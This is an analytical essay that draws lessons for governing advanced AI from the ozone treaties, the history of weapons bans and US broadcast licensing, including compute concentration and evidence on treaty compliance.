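# Lessons for governing advanced AI from the CFC phase-out, the laws of armed conflict and broadcast content rules

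## The three precedents and the question they are meant to answer

People who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often point to technologies that governments have limited before. Three have long records: ozone-destroying chemicals, the weapons and tactics that the laws of war restrict, and radio and television. Each gave rise to a regime, meaning a set of rules on one subject and the bodies and procedures that apply them. The regimes differ in age, legal form and how well they have worked. It is not obvious which precedent AI resembles, or whether resemblance is the right test.

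### Ozone, war and broadcasting

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related industrial chemicals destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. With less ozone, more of that radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and slows plant growth. Governments responded with the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which they share research and data, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals. Both treaties now have universal membership, with 198 parties, and the protocol covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. The treaties bind states, and each state must make its own manufacturers and importers comply. The protocol limits the quantity of a chemical in tonnes, weighted by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared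 with a tonne of CFC-11, a common CFC.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how parties may fight a war and with which weapons. It does not address whether a state had the right to go to war, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. It aims to limit suffering that serves no military purpose and harm to people who take no part in the fighting. States began to write the rules down with a Geneva convention on wounded soldiers in 1864 and a declaration at Saint Petersburg in 1868 against certain projectiles. Every state has since joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the law also binds non-state armed groups, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*. Some of the rules ban a weapon outright, as with chemical weapons. Others restrict how an army uses the weapons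 it is allowed to keep. For example, a commander must aim only at military targets, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Radio stations that share a frequency drown each other out, and more people want frequencies than can have them. In the United States, Congress passed a licensing law in 1927, and nobody may broadcast there without a federal licence. In a notice to stations, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which now issues the licences, describes the arrangement as a public trust in which the broadcaster gets free and exclusive use of a frequency and owes its community a service in return. The notice (FCC, 2026) traces this idea through almost a century of court rulings. Some of the broadcaster's duties concern content. Stations may not air obscene material at any hour, or indecent material between 6 a.m.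 and 10 p.m., when children may be in the audience. They also may not knowingly broadcast a false report of a crime or catastrophe that foreseeably causes substantial public harm. The FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019) sets out these content rules along with the ban on censorship that the agency must respect. The broadcaster's duties come with the licence, so they don't apply to newspapers, streaming services or networks that own no stations.

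The line between supervision and censorship is still in dispute. In April 2026 the FCC ordered the television network ABC to apply early for renewal of its station licences. ABC complied but objected that the order was an attempt to suppress free speech, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations* (2026).

### Advanced AI at the end of 2026

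Very few companies make frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three in America, against a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, puts Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) four months behind the American frontier. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the gap could be as long as nine months, partly because of American export controls. Both estimates are shorter than the two years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. A limit on American companies alone might delay frontier development by less than a year, unless Chinese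 developers depend on American progress more than these estimates suggest.

Computing capacity is spread more unevenly among countries than AI models are. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the world's AI-oriented data-centre capacity in 2024 at 13.8 gigawatts, of which the United States had 9.2, or 67 per cent. Published building plans would raise the American share to 73 per cent by 2030 and give China 2.5 gigawatts out of 48.5. These figures cover only sites the researchers could identify and plans companies have disclosed, so they may well understate China's capacity.

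AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses, and the harmless ones are worth a great deal of money. In a study of early nuclear policy, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the main differences between AI and the atomic bomb. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, and its economic value was unclear between 1943 and 1951. Private companies build AI, and businesses worldwide already use it. Paying customers will therefore oppose a rule that slows AI down from the time it is introduced.

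A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy almost for free. Once a developer publishes its weights, it cannot take them back. Publication is also a commercial strategy. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

But making such a file takes compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations it contains. Compute comes from specialised chips, and some stages of their supply chain are extremely concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage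 market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Layer of the AI supply chain | Index (Akimitsu) | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
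| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography (machines that print circuits) | 10,000 | 1 |

The top row and Gul's three champions need not conflict, because the two counts concern different things. Akimitsu's figure describes whose models people use, and people may use a model that is not the best in the world. The lower rows matter more to anyone who wants to limit AI. Akimitsu points out that the narrowest layers are in foreign or state hands, where American competition law cannot reach them, and that governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy instead.

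### Control points, checks and penalties

A control point is the thing regulators count, license or inspect under a rule, such as a tonne of CFCs, a transmitter or a computer chip. It need not be dangerous itself. A transmitter harms nobody, but it is large, it stays in one place and the station needs it. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024, in a paper that Akimitsu cites, that compute is an unusually good control point because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, anyone can quantify it, and few firms produce it. A file of model weights meets few of these criteria once it is on the internet.

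Verification means having others check that a party does what it promised. Enforcement means imposing consequences on a party that breaks a rule, or on a state that stays outside the regime. A regime can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, the FCC can fine a station, shorten its licence or send its renewal to a hearing, but it relies on complaints from the audience to learn of indecent broadcasts.

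Some rules hold without much of either through reciprocity, where each side keeps the rule because the other would otherwise stop. How well reciprocity works depends on the subject. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, where states exchange concessions and can bring claims against each other, with human rights, where one government gains little from another's good behaviour and treaties rely instead on reports and complaints. Disarmament and the fair treatment of prisoners of war differ from both because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. The article gives this as the reason for independent inspection in disarmament and humanitarian treaties.

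Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, gives reciprocity a much larger part in war. In a passage from *Army of None* (2018) that AI Safety Fundamentals reprints, he argues that fear of retaliation in kind is what restrains armies, and that a treaty mainly helps the two sides settle on the same limits. The two accounts can be reconciled. Retaliation needs no inspectors when the breach is a gas attack, because the victims know at once. But a state cannot retaliate against a breach it has not noticed, and a forbidden training run inside a data centre may go unnoticed. If so, reciprocity over AI would need verification first.

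### What a precedent can prove

Some writers treat earlier treaties almost as templates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with their inspectorates, as the strongest precedents for enforceable limits on AI, and Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious about the Montreal Protocol. It attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific consensus on the risk, substitutes that industry could identify, and money and technology for developing countries. It also notes that AI moves faster, involves a wider range of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. On that reading, copying the treaty text would achieve little where those conditions are missing.

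History can do more for AI governance than supply policies to copy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different, because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI is software with uses across the whole economy. Hatz replies that this objection applies mostly to transferring whole policies, such as proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of the works that discuss that idea stress its limits themselves.

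Other uses of the analogy need less similarity. History can supply concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rival states might deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the machinery behind it. It can also supply warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one study in Hatz's sample attributes this to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in the American lead. History can also broaden the range of options that seem possible, since the officials behind the plan seriously considered an international body that would own the world's uranium mines.

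Hatz argues persuasively that a failed transfer can still teach something, but these uses differ considerably in how much they prove. Serious people once considered a radical plan, which shows that others may do so again, but not that such a plan works, and this one did not. The sample is also skewed, because Hatz included only works that explicitly draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, so scholars who considered the analogy and dropped it would rarely appear. Hatz also repeats two cautions from these works, that we can't rerun history without the policy and that a single case is a sample of one.

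Comparing several technologies slightly reduces the problem of generalising from a single case. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It finds that physical assets are far easier to govern than non-physical ones, an early statement of a problem that affects all attempts to limit AI. With encryption, for example, the US government classed strong products as munitions for about two decades and restricted their export. Determined users got them anyway, American firms lost sales to foreign competitors, and the deliberately weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for decades. Vermeer warns policymakers against relying heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

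Vermeer's cases also show that a physical control point is not enough. Work on human embryos takes place in laboratories under strict rules, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers knew and did not stop him. Agreement among the people who do the work seems to matter about as much as physical control, and Vermeer finds less agreement about the risks of AI than there was about nuclear weapons.

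Vermeer did not cover these three regimes, but the same distinction between physical and non-physical things fits them quite well. CFCs are physical from factory to refrigerator. A broadcast is not physical, but the transmitter is, and the American rules regulate what is said on air through control of the transmitter. The laws of war cover physical weapons and also decisions that soldiers make in seconds, which no inspector can count. Frontier AI also has physical and non-physical parts, and much depends on which part a rule regulates. Vermeer notes that even effective control of the hardware might not be possible if general-purpose computers could one day produce dangerous models easily.

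To judge whether a given regime worked, one has to know what it limited, how anyone found out about a breach, what happened to the offender, what changed in the world, and how much of that change the rule caused.

The last of these is the hardest to answer. An army may forgo a weapon because a treaty forbids it or because the weapon works poorly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms on eight dimensions, describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. Armies gave up fairly little by forgoing them, so their restraint is weaker evidence about a technology that governments and companies badly want. The effect of the ozone treaties seems easier to isolate because chemists can model an atmosphere without them, though the models also depend on an assumption about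 industry. UNEP credits the protocol with avoiding 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century, compared with what it calls an extreme scenario, in which ozone-depleting substances grow by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year without any control. Atmospheric measurements cannot establish whether chemical companies would have sustained that growth.

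## The first bans on weapons, 1868 to 1949

In 1863 the Russian army acquired a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later the bullet's designers altered it to explode on hitting something soft as well, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use the new bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed an international ban. In December 1868 states adopted a declaration at Saint Petersburg that was the first formal agreement against particular weapons in war, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*.

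### Saint Petersburg and The Hague

The parties gave up any projectile lighter than 400 grams that was explosive or carried inflammable material. Because of the weight limit, the ban covered rifle bullets but not artillery shells, which no army meant to give up. According to the preamble, the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, disabling soldiers is enough for that, and a weapon that needlessly worsens their wounds goes beyond that aim. Later treaties adopted this reasoning. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, fits on a page and provides for no inspectors or penalties.

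The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 bound its parties only in wars with each other, so it did not apply in colonial wars. If a state outside the agreement joined either side, the ban lapsed for everyone in that war, under what lawyers call a *si omnes* (Latin for "if all") clause. The parties also reserved the right to negotiate again when science produced new weapons.

Tsar Nicholas II called the peace conference that met at The Hague in 1899. He gave humanitarian reasons, but he also had a financial one, because Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought quick-firing artillery that Russia could hardly afford to match. The conference adopted three declarations on weapons.

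One declaration from the first Hague conference prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", in the translation given in Putney's *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*. That wording covered aeroplanes before anyone had flown one. But the ban ran for only five years, and when the second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, Germany, France and Russia did not join.

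Another declaration prohibited bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body. British troops had used such bullets in India and Sudan, and newspaper reports of the wounds led to an outcry. The British delegate defended the bullets as necessary against "savage races". Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Few other armies used the bullets, so most governments gave up little. Britain joined in 1907, but the United States never signed.

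In the third declaration, the parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. Its text, in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, includes the same *si omnes* clause as the 1868 agreement.

### How the gas ban failed

Almost every state fighting in Europe in spring 1915 had accepted this rule. France, Russia, Belgium and Turkey had signed it in 1899, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had joined on 4 September 1900, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Allied reports at the time claimed 5,000 dead, but later historians put the number nearer 1,000.

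Germany argued that it had kept its promise because the gas came from cylinders, not projectiles. The political scientist James Morrow (2009) reports this defence in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* and adds that Germany later fired gas shells, which clearly broke the rule. The word "sole" allowed another defence, since an army could claim that a shell containing both gas and shrapnel had two purposes. Britain's translation of the declaration left that word out, though the French original had it. Neither argument applied to the separate ban on poison and poisoned weapons in the Hague regulations on land warfare.

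Britain replied with its own gas cylinders at Loos in September 1915. According to Morrow, French use began with minor breaches by local units and became centrally directed and plainly illegal from the Battle of Verdun in 1916. The United States was not a party to the gas declaration, so when it entered the war in April 1917, the ban no longer bound anyone under the *si omnes* clause. The most often quoted estimate for the whole war is about 1.3 million gas casualties, of whom some 90,000 died. More than half of those deaths are Russian, and historians have doubted the Russian figures.

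The drafters had defined the offence by the device that delivered the gas, so a state could avoid the ban by using a different device to get the same effect. Experts working for the League of Nations later developed another approach, which bans a substance according to why a state holds it. The Trench, a website on disarmament, traces this idea from the committees of the 1920s and early 1930s to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

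### The promise of 1925

After the war people feared that aircraft would drop gas on cities. EU Non-Proliferation e-Learning's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules* recounts how this fear and the precedent of 1899 led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol's parties agreed not to use poisonous gases or bacteriological methods in war. The ban no longer depended on projectiles, so states could not argue that it allowed gas released from cylinders. But the parties remained free to develop, manufacture and store gas, and they created no body to check compliance.

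France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others also attached reservations. They would keep the rule only towards other parties to the protocol, and would stop keeping it towards any enemy that used gas or whose allies did. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) distinguishes between limiting a rule to opponents who have accepted it and suspending the rule when an opponent breaks it. Together, these conditions meant that the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The freedom to keep stocks supported that promise, since a state without gas could not have answered an attack in kind.

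### Why armies kept gas off the battlefield

Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, but no army used it in battle in Europe, apart from isolated and disputed incidents.

The usual explanation for this restraint is fear of retaliation, which Scharre stresses in *Army of None*. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that a simple rule such as "no gas" works better than an ambiguous one. The wartime record supports the retaliation explanation. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised publicly that the United States would not use gas first and would retaliate if an enemy did. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against it, partly because Germany could respond with gas attacks on British cities.

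Two wars outside Europe seem to confirm the point. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia from December 1935, although both states had joined the protocol. Japan used gas extensively in China from 1937. Japan had not ratified the protocol, but it and China had both joined the 1899 declaration. Ethiopia had no gas to use in return, and China, as Morrow notes, could not match Japan's.

These cases fit the rival explanations almost as well. One is that armies were unready for gas warfare and expected little from it. European soldiers carried masks, which made gas less useful against them, while most Ethiopian and Chinese soldiers had none. A lack of stocks could plausibly explain why armies didn't use gas in 1939, but it is a weak explanation for 1944. By then Germany had made thousands of tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, and the Allies had nothing like it.

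Another explanation is a moral taboo. A taboo alone cannot explain the conduct of Germany, whose government murdered millions of people with gas in extermination camps while its army did not use gas on the battlefield. The victims in the camps could not retaliate. But the taboo may have protected only some people. At The Hague, the British delegate had defended expanding bullets as necessary in colonial wars. Most other governments rejected that argument, but the Italian and Japanese governments may later have thought of Ethiopians and Chinese much as the British delegate thought of Britain's opponents in those wars.

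The Pacific war is the hardest case for the retaliation theory to explain. By 1945 Japan could do little to American cities, and American planners had considered using gas against Japanese garrisons on the islands, but the United States still did not use it. Fear for Chinese civilians or allied troops might explain some of that restraint, and Roosevelt's dislike of gas probably explains some too. Retaliation therefore seems to be the largest cause of restraint in Europe, though masks, doubts about what gas would achieve and leaders' dislike of it also contributed. The protocol helped by marking the point at which restraint would end for both sides.

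### Submarines

The rules for submarines were also clear. Under the London treaty of 1930, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Germany accepted a 1936 protocol that restated this rule. But a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, and within months such attacks were routine.

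A submarine that obeyed the rule lost most of its value. To stop a ship and look after its crew, the submarine had to surface, where a single gun could sink it and a radio message could summon warships. It also had no room to take people aboard. Scharre and Lamberth give these practical difficulties as the reason early restraint with submarines did not last.

The threat of retaliation could not preserve the rule either. Eric Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, points out that a state may break a rule if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too. Britain relied on imports by sea, so Germany stood to gain from a war in which both sides sank merchant ships on sight. The United States adopted the same policy against Japan immediately after Pearl Harbor. This was risky because American supply ships were vulnerable, but Japan did not use its submarines against them,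 and Morrow says the Americans gained a huge strategic advantage as a result. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on this, citing British orders and American conduct in the Pacific.

### The Geneva Conventions of 1949

On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, Japanese officers in Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. American bombers had destroyed 22 per cent of the city's buildings in June. A Japanese law of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death, and the officers' leader, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that it was meant to deter further raids. In 1948 an American commission convicted Sato and 24 others and sentenced nine of them to death, though General MacArthur commuted the sentences. Morrow opens his study with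 this case. Each government treated the other side's conduct as criminal, but only the winner could go on holding trials after the war.

In 1949 states tried to replace this combination of revenge and victors' justice. They adopted four conventions, covering wounded soldiers, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Each defines the people it protects, and the fourth mainly protects civilians in the hands of an enemy or occupying power of which they are not citizens. A family in a city under enemy bombardment mostly falls outside that definition, and states did not adopt a treaty with general rules against indiscriminate attacks until 1977.

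The conventions also list grave breaches, such as wilful killing, torture and biological experiments on protected persons. Every party must make these acts crimes under its own law, search for suspects of any nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another party that will. The duty therefore applies even to states that took no part in the war, but for decades very few states acted on it.

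States also gave up the most obvious forms of reciprocity. Peeler explains in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the conference removed the *si omnes* clause and banned reprisals against protected persons. The 1929 convention on prisoners had already done part of this. A party must now treat its prisoners decently even if the enemy murders the prisoners it holds. Some scholars concluded that the law of armed conflict no longer depended on reciprocity. Political scientists have used data to try to settle the separate question of whether armies' conduct still did.

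### Does ratification change how armies behave?

Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, argues that ratification matters mainly because it strengthens reciprocity. His 2009 book draft details the data, which cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as prisoners, gas or bombing. Researchers scored how serious and frequent the violations were, and Morrow grouped the scores into four levels. The table shows the 947 cases for which there was evidence.

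| Level of compliance | Both sides had ratified the latest treaty | One or neither had ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Full: no reported violations | 42% | 39% |
| High: minor or infrequent violations | 34% | 30% |
| Low: frequent major violations | 17% | 24% |
| None: major violations on a massive scale | 7% | 6% |

These raw percentages, which suggest that ratification does very little, combine issues that differ greatly and don't show how one side's conduct depends on the other's. Morrow therefore estimated how much a state's compliance changes with its enemy's, holding other factors constant. Since each side influences the other, he replaced the enemy's actual compliance score with one predicted from other variables. He found that states respond to their enemy's conduct 28 to 162 per cent more strongly when both have ratified. Democracies also comply more when they have ratified, while ratification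 alone barely affects other states.

States retaliate quickly. After one side's first violation, the chance that the other side commits one within five days is almost five in six. Retaliation also stays within the same issue. Morrow found no regular pattern of states answering gas attacks by murdering prisoners, for example. This helps explain why the ban on gas held in Europe while the rules on submarines and civilians collapsed.

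Compliance varies most by issue. It is highest for gas and biological weapons and lowest for the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to how much an individual can do without orders. No soldier can use gas unless commanders supply it, so a gas attack reveals a government's decision. But any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian, and the enemy can't easily tell whether that was one soldier's crime or government policy. Similarly, in AI, a company's leaders decide on a training run that takes thousands of chips, but anyone who has downloaded a model can misuse it alone. If the pattern carries over, an agreement about large training runs would be easier to keep than one about misuse.

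Neither side used gas in 79 of the 102 pairs of enemies, but that figure may overstate the ban's effect. Morrow counted the absence of any report as full compliance and assumed that every state could have obtained gas. Some of those states may never have wanted it.

One of his simpler comparisons is also weak evidence that ratification improves compliance. On issues where individuals have little scope to break the rules, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs when both had ratified and in 37 per cent when neither had. But 80 of the 119 unratified pairs concern aerial bombing, on which no treaty in the data was ever in force. Without them, 24 of the remaining 39 pairs (62 per cent) complied fully, and the advantage of ratification disappears. The main estimates are more reliable because they allow for differences between issues.

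Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, tested whether states that have ratified the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately kill fewer civilians. They examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, dividing the world wars into separate fronts, and compared the number of civilians each side intentionally killed. They found no evidence that ratification reduced these killings, even for democracies or where both sides had ratified. The result held when they left out the world wars and when they used a different statistical model.

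How and why a state fought predicted how many civilians it killed. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues conclude that states kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Valentino and colleagues studied only the treatment of civilians, the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance, and civilians usually cannot retaliate against the army that attacks them. Morrow also agrees that joint ratification has no effect on its own, because in his account it works through the enemy's response. The studies also measure different outcomes. If a state kills 10,000 civilians instead of 50,000, far fewer people die, but the state may still be scored as a serious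 violator.

Another difference is that Valentino and colleagues' statistical comparison was between states that fought with similar strategies. If a treaty persuaded a government against a strategy of starving or terrorising civilians, their comparison would miss part of that effect. There is no direct evidence that this happened often, and the bombing and blockades of the world wars suggest that it did not.

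Neither study can show what the same states would have done without the treaties, since governments choose which ones to ratify and may prefer those they already intend to keep. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, tried to avoid this problem with a survey experiment on public support for following the laws of war. The results gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

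## Broadcast licensing and content rules, 1927 to 2022

A government that licenses broadcasters can take them off the air if they break its rules. The early weapons treaties had no comparable penalty, because no authority can disband the army of a state that breaks the laws of war. American regulators seldom used this power over broadcasters, and for much of the century people argued about whether regulators should judge programmes at all.

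### Interference and the public interest

A 1912 American law let the Secretary of Commerce issue radio licences, but in 1926 a federal court ruled that he could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. Stations then moved to better frequencies and raised their power, and about 200 new ones opened within months. Listeners in cities heard whistles and overlapping voices.

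In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission to assign each station a frequency, a power level and hours of operation. A licence lasted three years at most and gave the station no ownership of its frequency. The commission could grant or renew a licence only if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress did not define. The Act also forbade the commission to censor programmes. In 1934 Congress transferred these powers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the public-interest test.

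The commission soon began to judge what stations broadcast. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, describe two early cases. In 1928 the commission renewed the licence of WEVD, a New York station that belonged to the Socialist Party, but warned it to respect other people's opinions. A year later it refused to let a Chicago trade union federation increase its station's power and hours, reasoning that scarce frequencies should serve the general public and not one class.

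Interference explains why somebody has to assign frequencies, but it is less clear why that body should consider content. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court reasoned that when several applicants for one frequency all have the money and technical skill, the commission must choose between them on some other ground, such as the service each one offers. The Court also reasoned that because radio cannot be open to everybody, an applicant who is turned down has not lost the right to free speech. Lawyers call this argument the scarcity rationale.

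ITIF's *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements*, a think tank's 2026 submission, identifies a gap in the argument that a government must consider content when choosing between equal applicants. It can also choose by lottery or auction, and the FCC has since done both. Hazlett and Sosa also doubt the argument's starting point, calling the usual story of chaos in the 1920s fanciful. An Illinois court began protecting an established station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency in 1926, so property law might eventually have solved the problem of interference, but Congress acted first.

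### From a complaint to the loss of a licence

Content rules are conditions of an American station's licence. A case usually starts with a complaint from a listener, a rival or a campaign group. FCC staff dismiss most complaints. If one looks serious, they ask the station to explain itself, and the station starts paying lawyers. The FCC can then issue a reprimand. Since 1960 it has also been able to fine the station or renew its licence for less than the full term, so that the station must soon defend its record again. The next step is a formal hearing, after which the FCC can refuse to renew the licence or revoke it. The station can then appeal to a federal court.

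In 1930 the first commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley's radio station, KFKB. Brinkley ran a clinic in Milford, Kansas, where he implanted goat glands in men as a cure for impotence. On air he read out listeners' letters about their symptoms and prescribed medicines by number. Pharmacists who sold the medicines paid him a share. Brinkley called the refusal censorship, but an appeal court ruled in 1931 that the commission had not inspected any programme in advance and was entitled to judge a station by its past conduct. He then moved his broadcasts to a station just across the Mexican border, which reached American listeners with far more power than any American station was allowed to use. Mexico closed it about a decade later, after the two countries had agreed on how to share frequencies.

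The case of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, shows how reluctant the FCC could be to refuse a licence renewal. About 45 per cent of the people in its main service area were black, and the station favoured segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. In March 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers record a week of WLBT's broadcasts, and then asked the FCC not to renew its licence. The FCC replied that viewers had no right to take part in a licence case, and gave the station a one-year renewal. In 1966 an appeal court ruled that viewers did have that right and ordered a hearing. The FCC held one and renewed the licence for a full term. In 1969 the court cancelled the renewal, and a non-profit group took over the station in 1971.

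The loss of WLBT's licence was unusual. Between 1934 and the late 1970s, roughly 140 stations lost their licences, about three a year, while thousands were on the air. Lying to the commission was a more common reason than anything a station had broadcast.

Such a low figure could mean that the threat was empty, or that it worked so well that the FCC hardly ever had to carry it out. Some evidence supports the second reading. A station without a licence is worth little more than its equipment, and even a failed challenge is expensive. In *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) recalls that an FCC chairman coined the phrase "regulation by raised eyebrow" for the influence the agency had merely by seeming displeased.

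### The Fairness Doctrine

In 1949 the FCC set out what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. It required stations to cover controversial issues that mattered to their communities and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. Stations could decide how to meet the first duty, but the second was more demanding. From the early 1960s, a station had to provide free airtime for the other side if nobody would pay for it, and a related rule gave anyone personally attacked on air a right to reply.

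This rule reached the Supreme Court through a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In November 1964 the station carried a 15-minute programme in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis spent two minutes attacking Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free time to reply. The owner offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid, and Cook complained to the FCC, which took his side.

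In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), all eight justices who took part upheld the fairness doctrine. The Court reasoned that if a hundred people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, nobody has a right to broadcast like the right to speak or publish, and the government may require those who get a frequency to share it. The justices considered the objection that the doctrine would have a chilling effect, with stations avoiding controversy so they would not have to air free replies. They thought this speculative, but said they would reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

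Five years later the Court reached the opposite result for newspapers. A Florida law gave candidates for office a right to reply to criticism in the press, and Pat Tornillo, a union leader, used it to demand space in the *Miami Herald*. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Court unanimously struck down the law because editors decide what goes into a newspaper, and its opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. Many American cities by then had only one daily paper but several broadcasting stations, so a reader might have had less choice than a listener. The Court accepted that the newspaper industry had become concentrated, but did not think this justified government control of what papers printed.

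The justices in *Red Lion* apparently did not know how the case had come about. Hazlett and Sosa, drawing on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former head of CBS News, report that the Democratic Party had helped pay for Cook's book and monitored right-wing stations for attacks that would justify a demand for airtime. By the 1964 election, the campaign had sent stations 1,035 letters and obtained 1,678 hours of free time. Bill Ruder, a Kennedy administration official, later said the aim was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to go on.

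The Nixon administration used the same tools against the television networks. Charles Colson, a White House aide, telephoned the heads of CBS about once a month for two and a half years to complain about coverage. Allies of the president challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s two television stations in Florida, which kept them after three expensive proceedings. The newspaper itself needed no licence and continued to report on Watergate. Both parties had now used a vague standard and renewable licences to put pressure on broadcasters, and critics of the FCC accuse it of similar pressure in 2025 and 2026.

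Ordinary campaigners also learned to use the doctrine. Before a California referendum on recycling glass, supporters wired 500 stations to demand free airtime if the stations ran the drinks industry's advertisements. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements. According to Inserra, the FCC received more than 60,000 fairness complaints in 1970. Very few succeeded, and *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) lists the difficulty of proof among the reasons. The FCC seems to have cited the doctrine only once in refusing to renew a licence, that of a religious station in Pennsylvania in 1970, and the appeal court relied mainly on false statements the station had made about its plans.

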